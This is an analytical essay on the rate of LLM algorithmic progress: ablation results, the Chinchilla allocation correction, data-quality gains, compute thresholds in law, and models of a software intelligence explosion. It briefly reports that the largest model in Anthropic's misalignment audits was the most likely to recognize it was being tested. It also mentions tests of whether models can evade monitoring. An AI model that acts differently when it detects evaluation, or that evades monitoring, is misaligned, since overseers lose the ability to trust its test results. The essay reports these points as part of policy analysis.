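*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the most valuable improvements depend on compute, and Gundlach and colleagues later tested the idea on text. From published translation results, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues estimated that using the transformer was equivalent to giving earlier designs 20 to 50 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues' fits give a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

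Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models at two sizes, for 50,000 steps each. The table shows the gain over a baseline without any of the listed changes.

| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
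| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention computes ordinary attention faster without changing the result. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting all heads share their keys and values, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one close to the baseline. Sanderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect of these two methods depends on compute.

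The evidence for this is thin. At the larger size, the study lists a lower final loss for both methods than for the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1. The study also classifies layer normalization and rotary encoding as independent of compute, yet their combined gain fell by nearly half when the model doubled in size. Both sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the larger model was at an earlier stage of its training, which could explain some of the drop. Unlike in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains, which is 3.65 at the smaller size and 1.92 at the larger.

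The studies disagree most about mixture of experts. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it improves efficiency by a factor of 7 to 11, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of no more than 2. The 11 comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models that also differ in many other ways. The 7 comes from a comparison at equal compute per token and is harder to dismiss. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total gain for 2023 from a factor of 3,360 to about 11,800.

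Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, reached a similar overall conclusion from the published evidence. Apart from the transformer and the corrected allocation rule, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He puts methods that make long contexts practical, software tuned to particular hardware, and better data in separate categories.

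A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of the more than 40 innovations the field had produced. The commenter's examples included several features of DeepSeek's models and Muon, an optimizer said to be worth a factor of about 2. One of the study's authors replied that these innovations fall outside the period it covers, which ends in 2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate, which had been between 3 and 5, to 10.

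### The 2020 allocation rule

The division of compute between parameters and tokens is part of the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and token count should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for a tenfold increase in compute.

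By 2022, developers had trained models such as GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each, although the models ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects.

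Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. But these smaller changes are unlikely to explain such a broad improvement, and the result matched the predictions from more than 400 smaller runs.

The gain looks modest when measured by loss. Chinchilla's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, so Chinchilla's loss was about 4 percent lower. Differences of that size had looked minor in the 2020 shape tests.

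The Chinchilla formula estimates how much compute a poor allocation wastes. The table shows, for both published fits of the formula, how many times more compute each allocation uses than the best one needs to reach the same loss.

| Allocation | Original fit | Reanalyzed fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 2020 rule at GPT-3's compute (about 510 billion parameters) | 11 | 5.5 |
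| GPT-3 as trained (175 billion parameters) | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher as trained (280 billion parameters) | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 in their total from the original fit, assuming that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly. OpenAI evidently did not, since the rule would have made GPT-3 almost three times as large. The historical gain from correcting the rule was therefore probably smaller than 3.7, though still large enough to matter for runs that cost millions of dollars.

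The gain from the correction depends on scale, as does the gain from switching to transformers, but for a different reason. The two rules give nearly the same allocation at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is within the range of the 2020 experiments, so following the wrong one wastes almost no compute at that scale. They diverge as compute grows. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted for two years because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

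*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now train smaller models on far more text because smaller models cost less to run.

### How the 2020 rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's error to a learning rate schedule that was too long. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly attributes it to measurements taken early in training, before it had finished. Later experiments suggest other causes.

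Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its suspected flaws one after another, using more than 900 training runs and two datasets. At each step they measured the exponent relating the best model size to compute.

| Set-up, with each correction added to the last | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Compute of the final step over the vocabulary included | 0.70 to 0.71 |
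| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The starting point is higher than the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended because they had measured 0.88 and then lowered it to 0.73 to adjust for their inefficient batch size. Matching the learning rate decay to each run changed the exponent very little, and Porian and colleagues obtained the Chinchilla exponent with a constant learning rate.

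The optimizer settings mattered mainly for the smallest models. With batches of 524,288 tokens, these models reached their best training length after only a few hundred steps. Smaller batches allowed more steps but made each one noisier, and they worked well only after the team also raised β₂, which controls how long Adam averages the size of past gradients.

At low compute, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats, but neither made much difference at the larger scales in the study. Without these changes, small models looked worse than they were, which changed the slope of the fitted line and led to poor advice about much bigger models. Learning rate decay hardly affected the best allocation of compute, but its benefit to the loss increased with compute.

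Pearce and Song explained most of the error by the exclusion of embeddings. If a developer doubles a model's width and keeps the aspect ratio the same, the embedding tables double in size, while the rest of the model becomes eight times as large. In a very small model, where the embeddings dominate, the total size therefore roughly doubles. Suppose the developer follows the Chinchilla rule and also doubles the number of tokens. Someone who ignores the embeddings sees an eightfold increase in parameters and a sixteenfold increase in compute, so the exponent appears to be

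log 8 / log 16 = 0.75.

The distortion disappears in large models, where embeddings are a small part of the parameter count. Pearce and Song confirmed the distortion with their five tiny models. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two explanations overlap, since leaving out the embeddings also meant leaving out the compute of the final step. They differ on warmup, which Pearce and Song did not identify as a cause. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old warmup and the old way of counting, they got an exponent of 0.72, close to the published 0.73. Counting and warmup together therefore seem to account for the rule that developers followed.

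Leaving out the embeddings had given Kaplan and colleagues their clean result about shape, but it also helped to produce the wrong allocation rule.

### Better recipes and better data

All of these experiments compare models by their loss on a fixed kind of text, which makes it hard to measure the value of better training data. A model usually has the lowest loss on text that resembles its training set, whether or not it learned anything useful from that set. Patel and Han therefore compared models by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

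For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute, and making the same switch in datasets helped as much as using 12 times the compute.

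They found that the effects of recipe and data on the test score mostly add up, with their sum explaining 88 percent of the variation between combinations. The compute savings do not simply multiply. Separate savings of 3.7-fold and 12-fold would give 44-fold together, but the joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two findings are compatible because the compute needed to gain one more point can differ between low and high scores.

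The figure of 3.7 for recipes is in line with the other evidence on changes made after the transformer.

| Source | What it covers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Four changes since 2017, in very small models | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes from 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.7 |
| Byrnes | Changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 (informal estimate) | under 10 |

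Patel and Han gave several reasons not to apply their ratio to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so unhelpful text may harm them more than it harms large ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on it many times. Recipe improvements may matter more at scale because many of them prevent training from breaking down when models, contexts and computer clusters become very large. Small experiments don't measure this benefit because their training would not have broken down anyway.

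The size of the datasets could shift the ratio in the opposite direction. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. At 10²² FLOP, the model would need about 180 billion, or 20 passes over OpenWebText. A larger collection might then help much more than it did in these tests.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist mainly of questions in ordinary English. Programming tests could easily have reversed that order. All the models used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the study doesn't measure gains from better tokenizers or longer contexts.

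Other evidence on data is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. However, the researchers who ran that comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than algorithms whose benefits appear only when compute grows.

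However, better data cannot simply explain the gap between 3,360 and 22,000. Ho and colleagues' estimate used perplexity on fixed texts, and Byrnes expects better training data to improve that measure only slightly. Fogelson, a co-author of Gundlach and colleagues' study, has also said that the paper does not claim data must make up the difference.

### Is choosing data an algorithmic detail?

Patel and Han found that the best dataset saved more than 90 percent of the compute at a fixed scale. This is strong evidence that algorithmic details matter, if data selection counts as one. Otherwise, their result leaves only a 3.7-fold efficiency gain from six years of work on public model recipes, or about 24 percent a year.

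Better training data arguably counts as algorithmic progress, because developers select web pages with programs, and some train a separate model to predict which pages will be useful. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one commenter made this point about FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational pages. Another argued that synthetic data belongs with algorithms, since a better method for generating it produces better data, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go entirely from games against itself.

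But data and learning algorithms also differ in important ways. Any developer can use a published optimizer, while only the owner benefits from a private collection of books or expert answers. Filtering can only select from a limited stock of text. Some of the savings from synthetic data depend on compute that another model has already used. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

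Outsiders often cannot tell whether a gain came from better algorithms or better data. One commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 and matched their scores on a test of common sense. The commenter saw this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the difference just as well.

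Amodei and Betker, who made broad versions of the 2020 argument, would both expect a large gain from better data. Amodei's list of the few things that matter already includes data quality, and Betker held that the dataset determines nearly everything. Such a gain does contradict the stronger claim that progress comes from compute alone, because choosing better text at a fixed budget does not increase scale, whether or not one calls it an algorithm.

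## What the answer changes for compute limits and forecasts

Governments can measure computing power far more easily than they can predict a model's capabilities, so AI safety researchers care how much algorithms matter. If algorithmic details matter little, training compute is a good proxy for capability, and a limit on compute also limits capability. But if algorithms and data keep improving, developers can keep training stronger models with the same compute.

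Some laws already rely on this proxy. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the frontier models whose developers have safety obligations.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute have worrying capabilities. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of G each year, then after t years a developer can train an equally capable model with 10²⁶ / G^t FLOP. A model trained with just under the threshold will by then be as capable as one that would have needed 10²⁶ × G^t FLOP with the original methods. The table compares G = 3 and G = 10.

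| Years since the law | Compute for the original capability, at 3 times a year | The same, at 10 times a year | Strongest exempt model in original terms, at 3 times a year | The same, at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |

To keep covering the same capability, the legislature would have to cut the threshold to a tenth of its level every 25 months at the slower rate and every 12 months at the faster one. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.12 a year, which could be the case if the harshest criticism of the statistical estimates is right, the legislature would have to make that cut only every 20 years.

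The number of chips needed also falls. An Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 of them running for 100 days. Three years later, the same capability would take about 1,100 chips at the slower rate and 29 at the faster one. Inspectors can find a data center with 29,000 chips much more easily than a room with 29.

Estimating how quickly algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute threshold requires the efficiency gain for training runs at or below that threshold. Published rates of progress may overstate this gain. An improvement that depends on scale helps less in smaller runs, so it weakens the threshold more slowly than its effect on the largest models would suggest.

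### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above that amount, as long as it did not slow its internal research. If he is right, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would hardly constrain the leading companies.

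The disclosure does not show that the strongest Claude models were below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On these guesses, matching Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more, so the threshold still covers models of that strength. But another year of threefold gains would cut the compute needed to match Fable 5 to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

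The problem is harder for international agreements, because enforcing them requires detecting developers who are hiding. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the reasoning that inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. But each published advance lets a secret project use a smaller cluster. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov thought the answer depended on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.

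Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A single tenfold cut in a threshold offsets about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency grows threefold a year, or one year if it grows tenfold.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. He also said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes that comparison look doubtful for most of its own models. The concern about smaller developers is harder to dismiss, because a company with inefficient methods could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a fairly weak model, and each further cut to the threshold would bring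 more such companies under the law.

### Limits on loss or on research compute

Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem, because loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as compute. Kaplan objected that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning and would also be easy to manipulate. For example, a developer could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining and report a worse loss without making the finished model weaker. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this.

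Kaplan also feared that a limit on loss would push companies toward smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models with similar later training, the score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He considered this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

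Regulators could instead limit the compute that companies spend on research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

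A compute limit would apply to a quantity that is still growing fast. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Forecasts and the software intelligence explosion

Forecasts of AI capabilities depend just as heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a capability would take 10,000 times the compute of today's largest runs with today's methods. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, developers reach it in 6.6 years. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, they reach it in 3.7 years, and if it improves tenfold a year, they reach it in 2.5. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which originally had a median date of around 2050 for human-level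 AI. One critic thought this might be more than a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress.

These calculations assume that progress continues at a steady rate, but AI systems that do AI research could accelerate it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software. More efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software faster. If this loop keeps progress accelerating without more hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion, which limits on new chips would not prevent.

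Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, which forecasters call r. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the total research effort so far. The usual model is

A ∝ R^r.

Doubling R multiplies A by 2^r, so if r is 2, twice the cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient. The threshold for an explosion is r = 1. To see why, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the speed of research is proportional to A. Each doubling of A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while research runs twice as fast as it did before the last doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

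2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and r is 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. With r at 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months, and the feedback loop fizzles out. At exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples in a year while inputs double, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If efficiency instead grew tenfold while inputs doubled, r would be about 3.3.

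Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed model in which AI systems must become able to do more research tasks and must also use less compute on the tasks they can already do. Neither kind of progress can replace the other. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether one would occur.

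### Do scale-dependent gains inflate r?

During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would stay roughly constant. In the past it grew quickly, and some of the measured efficiency gains depended on that growth. Davidson gives made-up numbers for mixture of experts, which might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If researchers discover such a method in small runs but forecasters measure it in large ones, the forecasters will attribute to research a gain that came partly from extra compute, and their estimate of r will be too high.

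The error could determine whether an intelligence explosion happens. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, considers whether algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant. That would halve r, from an estimated 1.6 to 0.8, and he thought it could very plausibly block an explosion.

By November 2026 Davidson considered the bias small. He guessed that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves training compute little time to grow between a discovery and its measurement. In his made-up example, a company triples its training compute in a year. Its efficiency improves by a factor of 3.3 if the company measures it at the new budget, and by 2.5 if it holds compute fixed. Using 3.3 in the formula for r would overstate r by 31 percent, since log 3.3 is about 1.31 times log 2.5.

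More frequent measurements shrink this error. Suppose the company's new methods arrive evenly through the year and their advantage grows steadily with the logarithm of compute. If the company measures every three months and multiplies the results, its estimate of r will be about 8 percent too high. A true r of 0.9 would then be estimated as 0.97, which is still below the threshold. A single measurement at the end of the year would give 1.18.

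This is a good reply if companies do measure progress that way, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. Davidson calls on the companies to publish the relevant data. His reply also does not help with public estimates that compare models many years apart.

A more basic difficulty is finding the improvements. Scale-dependent methods can look unimpressive in small tests, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, and some might make small models worse. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the same issue for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Measuring past gains more often would not help them recognize a method that improves results only in runs larger than their budgets allow.

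Ho finds the net effect of all this unclear. He thinks many forecasts assumed software progress that was too slow, about threefold a year rather than his guess of tenfold, and correcting that would roughly double r. But the forecasts also leave out the contribution of growing training compute, and including it would lower r. Automated researchers might find methods that work well without more compute, though Ho suspects this is hard because human researchers would otherwise have found more of them. He ended up thinking an explosion was less likely than he had before, but still possible. He puts the chance of a gain as extreme as 100,000-fold in a year at about 15 percent.

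### Would a limit on compute also slow algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues infer that if most efficiency gains appear only as training runs grow, anything that stops the growth, including regulation, energy shortages or a lack of chips, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. In their example, a developer trains the same design every year with more compute, and its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63 percent a year. That rise would end as soon as compute stopped growing. A forecaster who extended the historical trend would then underestimate how much a cap on compute could slow progress.

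They also infer that large developers have benefited most, because they estimate a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets but perhaps only a 20-fold gain for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A small developer who copies a frontier laboratory's methods would gain less from them, so a threshold should be somewhat harder to evade with little hardware.

Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence against relying on this effect. Its models kept improving in 2026 even though most training runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company must have found gains that did not require ever larger runs. But its total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the disclosure is little help in estimating how fast the company would have progressed with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, synthetic data and training combined.

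### If the gains came mostly from data

Patel and Han's finding that better data helped more than better recipes is a problem for fixed compute thresholds. A developer can switch to a better dataset without using more compute, so capability below the threshold can rise even if learning algorithms do not improve. But the gains may spread unevenly. Anyone can download a published dataset, but a covert project could not easily copy a company's private collection of expert demonstrations. It might still get some of the benefit by training on the outputs of the company's models.

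The result supports both sides of the debate over a software intelligence explosion. Data-driven gains may not depend on growing training compute, and Ho suggests that AI systems could perhaps drive an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. If so, the argument about scale-dependent algorithms is much weaker.

Developers have improved their training data largely by drawing on what people already know. They filter human writing, pay experts for demonstrations and turn existing software into training exercises. Once AI systems surpass the best human work, they will have to create better examples themselves, which Forethought expects to be harder. Doing so is still possible, because a system can often set a difficult problem and check the answer more easily than it can solve the problem.

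Davidson argues that poorer access to good data would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. If successive doublings would have taken 12, 8.5 and 6 months, and the poorer data makes each one take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, each still shorter than the last. The argument holds only if the percentage delay stays about the same. If better data becomes harder to create with every step beyond human ability, r falls and the acceleration could stop. Davidson notes that data in many areas has already been approaching the best human quality, so if progress in those areas has not slowed, that would suggest the effect is small.
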